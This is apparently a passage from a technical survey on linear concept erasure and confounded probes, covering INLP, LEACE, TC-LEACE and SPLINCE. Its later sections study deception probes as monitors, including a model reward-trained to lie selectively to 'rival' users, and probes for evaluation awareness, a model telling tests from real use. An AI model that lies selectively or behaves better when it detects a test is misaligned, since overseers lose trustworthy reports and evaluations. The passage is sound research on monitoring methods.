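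However, the number of rounds is a poor estimate of how many dimensions carry a property. The gender labels in this experiment came from one direction. In the example with two measurements, INLP would need two rounds and would delete all the data, while removing the difference in means takes one projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this alternative, called Mean Projection, on the gender experiments. A single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours and similarity scores less.

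INLP did better on one test of biased associations between groups of words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that this means it removes subtler bias, partly because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had stopped working. Those later rounds would be removing dimensions for some other reason.

### The condition for complete linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. This is equivalent to every coordinate of the hidden state having zero covariance with the class labels.

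If all the class means are equal, no linear probe has lower expected loss than a constant prediction can achieve. This holds for any convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as the loss from giving every member of the class the probe's average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that average is its prediction for the class mean. When the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor can do at least as well as the probe.

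The theorem does not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every score, because two groups with equal means can have distributions of different shapes. However, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

An erasing projection P must therefore map the difference in means to zero (Pc = 0). Removing one direction is always enough for a yes-no property on the data used to estimate that direction. A property with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

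Many projections satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. Its general formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

where μ is the mean hidden state. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, and its pseudoinverse W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the property after whitening. For a yes-no property and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

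r(h) = h − δ × [w·(h − μ)]/(w·δ)

where δ is the difference in means and w = Σ⁻¹δ has the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses the probe's weights to decide how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the difference in means. Mean Projection uses δ for both purposes. The LEACE projection is usually oblique, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the space they land in.

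In an example from Belrose and colleagues, a coordinate x₁ and a property Z are independent, each equal to −1 or 1, and a second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + Z. The means of the two Z classes differ only in x₂. Orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE has w = (−1, 1), so it subtracts x₂ − x₁ = Z from x₂ and leaves x₂ = x₁, an average squared change of 1. Both edits remove Z, but LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that came from x₁.

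Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to remove information about 18 part-of-speech classes from the hidden states of BERT, a language model. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left classification accuracy above the majority baseline.

### When the eraser can use the labels

LEACE needs labels to estimate δ and w, but after that it can edit unlabelled texts. If a label is available for every text, an even smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues show that the closest states to h with zero covariance with the property are

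h′ = h − Σ_hN Σ_NN⁺ (N − E[N])

where Σ_hN contains the covariances between h and N, Σ_NN is the covariance matrix of N, and E[N] is the mean of N. This is the least-squares residual from regressing every coordinate of h on N, plus a constant that restores the original mean. Di Cicco's adjustment for prompt length is the same operation with a continuous control.

For a yes-no property, the formula becomes h′ = h − δ(N − p), where p is the share of examples with N = 1. With balanced classes, the edit subtracts half of δ from examples with N = 1 and adds half of δ to the others.

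Unlike ordinary LEACE, this version risks adding information about N to the hidden states, because the size of the edit depends on the label. EleutherAI, a research organization, warns in a blog post that the method can make a property easier to extract by nonlinear means. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the property better than networks trained on the original data.

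### What remains when the target and nuisance are correlated

Erasing N has a less obvious effect when N is correlated with the target. Suppose that

h = Tu + Nv + noise

where u and v are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. T and N are each 1 half of the time and agree in 90% of examples. The hidden state contains a clean direction for each property, since u·h equals T plus noise and v·h equals N plus noise.

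T averages 0.9 among examples with N = 1 and 0.1 among those with N = 0. The class means for N therefore differ by v + 0.8u, not just by v, and any projection that erases N must map this direction to zero. The only direction orthogonal to it in the plane of u and v is u − 0.8v. Apart from scale and noise, the only score left in the plane is T − 0.8N.

Apart from a constant, this is the residual of T on N, because regressing T on N gives a slope of 0.8. The table below compares it with the score left after removing v alone.

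| T | N | Share of examples | Score after removing v + 0.8u | Score after removing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | −0.8 | 0 |

The score T − 0.8N, which remains after erasure, averages 0.1 whether N is 0 or 1, so it is uncorrelated with N. But editing a text to change N from 0 to 1 while keeping T fixed lowers this score by 0.8. The same edit would not have changed u·h in the original hidden states, but erasure removed that score.

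The remaining score also barely separates the two common kinds of example, which make up 90% of the data and now score 0.2 and 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the AUROC for T is 0.92 using u·h but 0.64 using the remaining score. A researcher who saw only the 0.64 might conclude that the hidden states contain little information about T beyond N, although u·h still measures T directly in the unedited states.

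INLP can do even more damage here. With the same noise, a least-squares probe for N has weights proportional to v + 0.59u, because variation in T among examples with the same N acts as noise for the probe. Removing this direction leaves the score T − 0.59N, whose average still differs by 0.21 between the two values of N. If INLP continues until N is no longer linearly predictable, the next round removes this score too, and T is no longer linearly predictable either.

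The alternative is to remove the difference between N = 1 and N = 0 among examples with the same T. In this example the within-class difference is v, and projecting it out leaves T intact. The score no longer responds to edits of N, and its AUROC for T is still 0.92. However, N can still be predicted from T, because the two are equal in 90% of examples. Klein's projection also used differences within each target class, which helps to explain why its probe responded less to gender edits but lost almost no AUROC.

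### Marginal and within-class erasure

Marginal erasure removes the overall difference in means between N = 0 and N = 1, and within-class erasure removes the difference within each class of T. He and colleagues prove that these two goals conflict whenever T and N are associated. Suppose an erased state has the same mean for N = 0 and N = 1 within each class of T. The overall means of the two N groups can then differ only because the groups contain different shares of T = 1. In the example, that difference is 0.8 times the difference in means between the T classes, so it is zero only if the T classes also have the same mean. An eraser that preserves a linear signal for T must therefore leave N linearly predictable, either overall or within at least one class of T.

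Their general formula splits the covariance between the hidden state and N into a within-class part and a part that comes through T. Applied to the example, it gives

v + 0.8u = 0.36v + 0.8(u + 0.8v)

The first term comes from differences within the classes of T. The second, 0.8(u + 0.8v), is 0.8 times the difference between the T classes. Marginal erasure has to remove the sum of the two, so it also removes information about T that no one intended to delete.

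In 2020, Ravfogel et al. noted a practical case of this conflict, in which gender could be hidden across a data set overall but remain predictable among nurses. They therefore modified INLP so that each round trained its classifier on examples from one randomly chosen profession. He et al. propose a direct counterpart to LEACE called task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It estimates the covariance between the hidden state and N separately for T = 0 and T = 1, then removes both directions with one projection. Once fitted, the projection needs neither label.

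The comparison used 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the nuisance was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. This difference of 0.77 is an association close to that in the worked example. The results below are for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

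| Measure | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Difference in AUROC between treated and untreated pneumothorax | +0.063 | −0.194 | +0.033 |
| AUROC of logistic regression for a tube, within diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The second row shows the predicted change of sign. Before erasure, the probe detected a pneumothorax more easily when the patient had a tube. After LEACE, a tube made detection harder, just as N = 1 lowers the score T − 0.8N. About 73% of the lost AUROC came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one.

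The third row reflects both the conflict between the two goals and the use of new data, because an eraser's guarantee holds only on the data used to fit it and He and colleagues tested on other patients. In a later exploratory analysis, they fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they gave the classifiers. Logistic regression then predicted tubes within the two diagnosis groups with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The conflict between the two goals would produce AUROCs slightly above chance, like those after LEACE.

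The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE matters much less when the association is weak. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the AUROC loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between groups. The methods were about equal in the middle third, and TC-LEACE was very slightly worse in the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, the advantage of TC-LEACE was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

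Marginal erasure can fail even when T and N are independent. Suppose N = 1 shifts the hidden state by v when T = 1 and by −v when T = 0, and T is balanced. The shifts cancel when averaged over T, so LEACE has nothing to remove, even though N is linearly predictable within each class of T.

Erasure that uses each example's label can add information about N within a class of T. If h = Tu + noise, the hidden state contains nothing about N beyond what T implies. If T and N also agree in 90% of cases, the means for the two values of N still differ by 0.8u. Subtracting this difference according to each example's N label turns the score u·h into T − 0.8N plus a constant, so N becomes decodable among examples with the same T. He and colleagues observed an effect of this kind on the X-rays. After they residualized the embeddings on tube status, a nonlinear classifier's AUROC for tubes within diagnosis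 was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original embeddings.

Within-class erasure suits a researcher who wants a score for T that does not respond to N. If the goal is instead to prevent any linear prediction of N, even at some loss of T, marginal erasure is more suitable.

### What coefficients refitted after erasure mean

After marginal erasure, a probe refitted to predict T finds the best linear score for T among scores that have zero covariance with N in the fitting data. A regression that includes N as a covariate instead allows the score to correlate with N, as long as the coefficients account for that correlation.

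The two procedures give different weights in the worked example. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, regressing T on the hidden state and N gives partial coefficients of 0.26 on u and 0 on v. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a least-squares probe trained on label-residualized hidden states has the same weights. On unedited states, these weights give a score that responds only to T. A probe refitted after projection is equivalent to weights of 0.18 on u and −0.14 on v. The negative weight is needed to make the score's covariance with N zero, and does not mean that the model represents N as the opposite of T.

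Two researchers could thus both say that they trained a probe "with N removed" and report different directions. Even a single probe's scores can relate to N differently depending on which states the researcher applies it to. The first probe also gives T − 0.8N, up to scale, when applied to the residualized states it was trained on.

Projecting out a direction leaves the states in fewer dimensions, so many different weight vectors give a refitted probe exactly the same scores. For example, adding a vector orthogonal to every projected state to the weights changes the coefficients but not the predictions. The probe's scores are therefore safer to interpret than its individual coefficients.

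Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the target during erasure. Their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an earlier version), imposes two conditions:

PΣ_hN = 0 and PΣ_hT = Σ_hT

The first erases N. The second keeps every covariance between the hidden state and T at its original value. Among projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the hidden states least. Its formula, for centred data, is

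P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

As in LEACE, W whitens the data. The columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the whitened data's covariance with N. The columns of V span the whitened data's covariance with T and the directions orthogonal to both covariances. If the covariances with T and N lie in exactly the same direction, the two conditions contradict each other and the method cannot work.

The second condition affects the projection's range, which is where the projected states end up, but not its kernel. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions when a linear or logistic probe is refitted without regularization, provided the loss has a unique minimum. Both projections let the probe produce the same set of scores, so the fit selects the same one. For a yes-no nuisance, SPLINCE, LEACE and Mean Projection all remove the difference in means,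 so they share a kernel and none gives an unregularized refitted probe an advantage.

In the worked example, projecting out the direction does change the scores from a fixed readout. If a researcher keeps u as the readout and applies it to the edited hidden states, it gives the following scores, ignoring noise and constants.

| Projection | Value of the fixed readout |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Mean Projection) | 0.61(T − 0.8N) |
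| LEACE | 0.68(T − 0.8N) |
| SPLINCE | 2.78(T − 0.8N) |

SPLINCE restores the average difference between the T classes to its original value of 1 by magnifying the same residual, along with its noise. Changing N at fixed T now moves the readout by −2.2, so preserving the covariance with T does not ensure that the readout measures only T.

The scale matters if the researcher doesn't refit the readout, or refits it with a penalty on large weights, because the readout needs large weights to use a small signal. According to Holstege et al., these are the two cases in which the projection's range affects predictions. The X-ray results from He et al. agree with the theorem. SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear probes. SPLINCE also has the same conflict between marginal and within-class erasure as LEACE, because they have the same target.

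Refitting a classifier after erasure can also bring back part of a disparity that the erasure appeared to fix. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. They measured how accurately a classifier identified professions, and the gap between men and women in the share identified correctly. After erasure, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE makes average linear scores equal for men and women overall, but not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can still have such a gap.

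### Why invertible edits remove nothing from a refitted probe

An edit can greatly shrink the component along a direction without removing it. If a researcher multiplies the v coordinate of every hidden state by 0.1, a probe fitted before the edit will respond much less to N, but a new probe with 10 times the weight on v can recover the original score exactly. The same is true if the researcher subtracts 99% of the component.

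Suppose an edit maps each state h to h′ = m + A(h − m), where m is a fixed centre and A is an invertible matrix. Because A is invertible, any linear score w·h + b on the original states can still be computed from the edited states, using weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a suitable constant.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) shows that a method whose name suggests removal can amplify instead. A conceptor is a soft filter based on the covariance of hidden states that express some trait, such as sycophancy. Its complement shrinks deviations from the trait's mean by a factor of 1/(1 + α²λ), where λ is the variance in a given direction and α is a setting called the aperture. The factor can be small but is never zero. In the configuration studied, the method then doubled the result, and all 21 fitted edits expanded every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

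They compared the conceptor complement with LEACE and INLP on three language models and seven traits. For each split of the data, they fitted the eraser on 120 examples, trained a new regularized probe on 40 and tested it on another 40. The table gives averages over models and traits, with random projections of the same size for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

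| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, 1 dimension | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Random, 1 dimension | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 dimensions | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Random, 20 dimensions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

The probes in this experiment were regularized with a penalty on large weights, so the algebra did not guarantee that their accuracy would stay the same after the conceptor edit. A stronger edit could have lowered their accuracy without removing any linear information. A drop in a regularized probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an edit has erased a property, and researchers should also check whether the edit is invertible.

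LEACE's projection removes a direction completely, but new probes still performed well above chance because 120 examples are too few to estimate the difference in means accurately in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. He et al. show that, for a strong signal, the squared size of the difference left on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. Fitting the eraser on more examples would therefore reduce the remaining difference. More data would not help an invertible edit, which erases nothing regardless of how many examples are used to fit it.

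## When the target and the confound cannot be told apart

Removing a confound from hidden states makes the average hidden state the same for each confound group. If the target and the confound agree on every example, this also removes all linear signal for the target, whatever the model represents. The probe then falls to chance, which is easy to mistake for a finding about the model.

### A control identical to the label

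Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalizes from cases, and abduction picks the best explanation of some evidence. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents the three differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They labeled each question's reasoning type by its benchmark alone. A logistic probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of 40, predicted these labels with 100% cross-validated accuracy.

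The benchmarks also differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. Questions in αNLI have two answer options, while those in the other two benchmarks have four. To remove such differences, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the source benchmark, the number of options and the response length, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). They subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that task format explains the whole separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

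The calculation would have come out the same way if that conclusion were false. Take just two reasoning types and two benchmarks. Let R be the reasoning type and D the benchmark, each coded 0 or 1, and suppose that

h = Ru + Dv + noise

where u is the model's representation of the reasoning type and v is everything else that differs between the benchmarks. Because R = D for every question, this is the same as h = D(u + v) + noise. Regressing h on D and subtracting the prediction removes all of D(u + v), up to a constant, and leaves noise. It does so if u is zero, so that the model has no representation of reasoning types, and it does so if u is much longer than v. The data determine only the sum u + v, and no statistical adjustment can divide that sum into its parts.

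Three classes behave in the same way, because regressing out the source benchmark leaves them all with equal means. The ridge penalty preserves some of the original differences, but at most about 0.4% with 250 questions per class and a penalty of 1, a common default. The fall from 100% to chance therefore follows from the way the researchers assigned the labels. Sahoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the source benchmark. Its labels were identical to the first probe's, so it was the same probe, and its accuracy necessarily also fell from 100% to about 33.5%.

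The study establishes that the probe's 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate representations for types of reasoning, since the probe could have reached it by distinguishing the benchmarks. But its chance accuracy after controlling for the benchmark doesn't show that such representations are absent.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest controlling only for option count and response length instead. That would probably remove too little of the confound. When they compared only LogiQA and ARC questions, nearly all of which have four options, the probe was still almost perfect. Removing option count can change little in that comparison, and the two benchmarks would still differ in vocabulary and subject, so a surviving signal would be just as ambiguous. Response length is also a doubtful control, because the model writes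 its response after it computes the hidden state. If some kinds of reasoning take more words, length is a mediator. Their other suggestion, to look for different types of reasoning within one benchmark, is better because it keeps the source constant.

One of their supporting checks seems to have gone wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy and treat this as partial separation of the reasoning types, but 33.3% is chance accuracy. Labeling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would give about 66.7% accuracy, so the classifier apparently didn't use the number of options.

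### What the behavioural evidence adds

Two further experiments in the study don't rely on residuals, so in principle they could distinguish the target from the confound. In one, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each of the three types of reasoning and measured the cosine similarity between its hidden states and those of the model's written answers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The closest description matched the benchmark's intended type for 42.5% of answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They interpreted this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

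However, they had also said that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy, and 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance for a sample of this size. The excess could come from subject matter, since an answer about a science experiment may resemble a description that mentions patterns and observations. Nobody has shown that this similarity measure can recognize types of reasoning, for instance by testing it on texts that people have labelled. Until someone does, neither high nor low agreement is much evidence of how the model reasons.

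The other experiment tested steering. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for two reasoning types and added it to the model's hidden states while the model retried up to 15 questions it had answered incorrectly. The model got 40.0% right with this direction, compared with an average of 31.7% with random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

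On 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Even a significant result would not have shown whether u or v had changed the answers, because the added vector was the difference between benchmarks, u + v.

### The ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies lie detection when two candidate labels agree on every example in the fitting data, which it calls perfect aliasing. Researchers have proposed using linear probes to monitor models for deception. One approach is to fit a probe on cases where the model is supposed to tell the truth, then apply it where the model may be lying. A below-chance score on a deceptive model does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

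Jayabahu's game produces the same result from the labels alone. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

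The model outputs one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on each trial. This keeps the output letter from becoming a third label that is perfectly correlated with the other two.

On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted there to detect the truth is also a probe for the prescribed answer. To see what happens on rival trials, code the true bit T and the prescribed answer A as −1 or 1, and let

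h = Tu + Av + noise

with u and v at right angles. For allies A = T, so the hidden state is T(u + v) plus noise. A probe that uses the difference in means has weights proportional to u + v. For rivals A = −T, so the hidden state is T(u − v) plus noise, and the probe's score is

T(u + v)·(u − v) = T(|u|² − |v|²)

plus noise. If v is longer than u, the bracket is negative and the probe ranks rival trials in reverse order of truth. The truth is still there, since u·h increases with T on every trial. The ally trials fix the sum of the two components, but performance on rivals depends on the difference between their squared lengths.

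On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so for any set of probe scores, the AUROC for one equals 1 minus the AUROC for the other. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 as a truth detector therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, truth probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in all three runs. A linear readout of the prescribed answer and the user's role could not have reached 1.000, because the truth matches the prescribed answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role computes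 that.

The comparison changed the amount of data as well as its composition. The mixed probes had 700 fitting examples and the ally probes about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Too little data is unlikely to have caused the AUROC of 0.006, because it would make a probe noisy and move its AUROC towards 0.5, whereas this probe put almost every pair in the wrong order. Adding ally trials would not help to distinguish the two labels, because the labels agree on every ally trial. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels would still require an equal-sized run.

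Aliasing makes inversion possible but not inevitable. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally probe's AUROC on rivals was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and it stayed at zero from layer 29 on. In every inverting model whose layers Jayabahu plotted, ally probes ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. This would fit the algebra if the component for the prescribed answer grows in later layers. In two other reward-trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the ally probes did not invert and scored 0.815 and 0.969. These models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time without lying selectively. Their overall deception rates of 0.465 and 0.535 do not distinguish this from selective lying, and Jayabahu recommends splitting such rates by the true bit.

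The prompt in the main experiment states the bit, so the successful probes may have read a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to compare the lengths of two queues to work out the bit. For a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But three attempts at reinforcement learning in this version failed to produce a model that lied only to rivals, so the result for the fully deceptive model comes only from the version that states the bit.

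*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes an earlier case of aliasing with the same structure. A direction fitted only on affirmative statements can separate true from false ones on many topics but fails on negated statements. Fitting on both kinds revealed two directions. One points from false to true for all statements. The other does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. The two agree on affirmative statements, just as truth and the prescribed answer agree for allies.

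### Refitted and frozen probes

Aliasing also affects comparisons between models or prompts. A researcher can fit a new probe for each condition, or fit one probe and apply it unchanged (a frozen probe). Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of an instruction about how to answer rivals. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the frozen probe was fit on one reference wording.

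Across the other 14 wordings, probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Validation on more ally trials could not have revealed this difference, because both probes classified that wording's held-out ally trials perfectly.

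The model's behaviour does not explain the spread in scores. The model lied on 80.3% of rival trials under one wording and 80.5% under another, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Ally trials don't determine how much a probe relies on the truth and how much on the prescribed answer, so small changes in the fitting data may shift it from one to the other. A researcher who saw only the refitted scores could easily conclude that some wordings make the model hide the truth.

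Freezing a probe has its own weakness, because the property may have a different direction in the new condition. Jayabahu fitted mixed probes on the version with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit, where their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 for the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the inferred version reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests whether an old readout still works, while a refitted one tests whether any linear readout can be learned. If only the refitted score changes between conditions, the researcher cannot attribute the change to the model's representation.

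### When the labels agree on most examples

Perfect aliasing is the limiting case of collinearity. If two balanced yes-no labels agree on a fraction g of examples, their correlation is 2g − 1, and the variance inflation factor grows without limit as g approaches 1. Only the examples on which the labels disagree can distinguish them, so Jayabahu proposes checking how many such examples a data set is likely to contain. The last column below uses a minimum of 25 such examples.

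| Agreement between the labels | Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Examples needed for 25 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 | 500 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite | No number is enough |

These are expected counts. Passing the check does not guarantee a precise estimate, or that the disagreements include enough examples of both classes.

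The amount of agreement can depend on how the model behaves. Some deception probes learn to distinguish prompts that tell the model to be honest from prompts that tell it to lie, and researchers then use them to detect lying. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, then on questions where the second kind calls for a lie, the labels "told to lie" and "is lying" agree at a rate of

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

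where d₁ is the share of lies under the honest instruction and d₂ the share under the deceptive one. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of such trials, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, which made the agreement 100%. An obedient model is convenient for generating lies, but it leaves no way to tell whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

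### Crossing the two factors

If the target and nuisance labels agree on every example, separating them requires examples on which they disagree. A crossed design provides these by including every combination of the target and the nuisance. With equal numbers in each combination, the nuisance averages out of the difference between the target classes. Regression on the nuisance then also becomes informative, because the nuisance no longer predicts the target label.

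Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use (deployment). Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than with real users. Probes for it are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real requests, so the label "evaluation" cannot be separated from the look of a benchmark, such as a question followed by four lettered options.

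Devbunova first trained this standard kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of exam questions, science questions and school mathematics. The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each group had 1,076 prompts, and Devbunova matched the groups in length. She then added the two missing combinations, deployment prompts in benchmark format and casual evaluation prompts. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems for the former. She took the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, for the latter. She trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation, using hidden states from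 layer 24.

| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe | Probe trained on crossed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first lines | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's answers follow format in all four rows. The comparison between the last two is the most persuasive, because the requests have the same origin and differ only in the rewriting, yet the results are 0.0% and 94.5%. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. The details of the rewriting did matter, since the 94.5% figure was only 55–70% before Devbunova removed stray answer fields that DeepSeek-V3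 had added.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret because the two added groups are stand-ins. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue need not contain a question or any other sign of a test, and it counts as evaluation only because of its source. A probe that classifies 100% of these lines as evaluation may be recognizing MuTual. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and the rewritten messages may carry traces of DeepSeek-V3's style.

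Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out 20% of prompts from the same four groups, which does not address this concern. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can usually divide four compact groups in any way. A probe could probably also have learned an arbitrary division that separated the benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages from the other two groups. Crossing evaluation with format broke the aliasing between them, but each prompt's source still determines its label. Testing on a casual evaluation data set not used in training would show whether the probe had learned more than which sources carry which label.

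### Why beating simple baselines is not enough

Before Devbunova's study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) had addressed surface features by comparing its probe with simple classifiers. The probe's direction was the difference between Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether it was being tested. On a set of testing and deployment prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe captured meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not just spurious correlations.

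The comparison shows only that neither length alone nor special characters alone produced the result. Benchmark format has many other features, including lettered options and stock phrases, and a probe can combine them. The standard probe in Devbunova's study would have passed the length comparison easily, because she had matched the prompts on length, but its predictions still followed format. Nguyen and colleagues reported signs of the same problem. Prompts that their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and it misclassified some mathematics questions from real users as tests. They had also chosen the probe's layer by its AUROC on the same prompts, which tends to inflate the reported score.

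The testing prompts in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so surface form alone largely separates them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of the scores two other studies had reported on the set.

Noël also found aliasing in the prompts used to fit such directions. If a researcher always announces an evaluation with the same words, those words appear in every fitting example that represents evaluation and in no others. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of presenting ordinary use, and placed the same task text inside each combination. Directions fitted with the same combination on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions fitted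 with different combinations had a cosine similarity of 0.37.

Changing the wording was enough to reverse a conclusion about model size. When the announcement of the evaluation stayed the same and only the presentation of ordinary use changed, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 across four Qwen2.5 models. Using more wordings can fix this, but adding tasks cannot, because the wording would still match the label on all of them.

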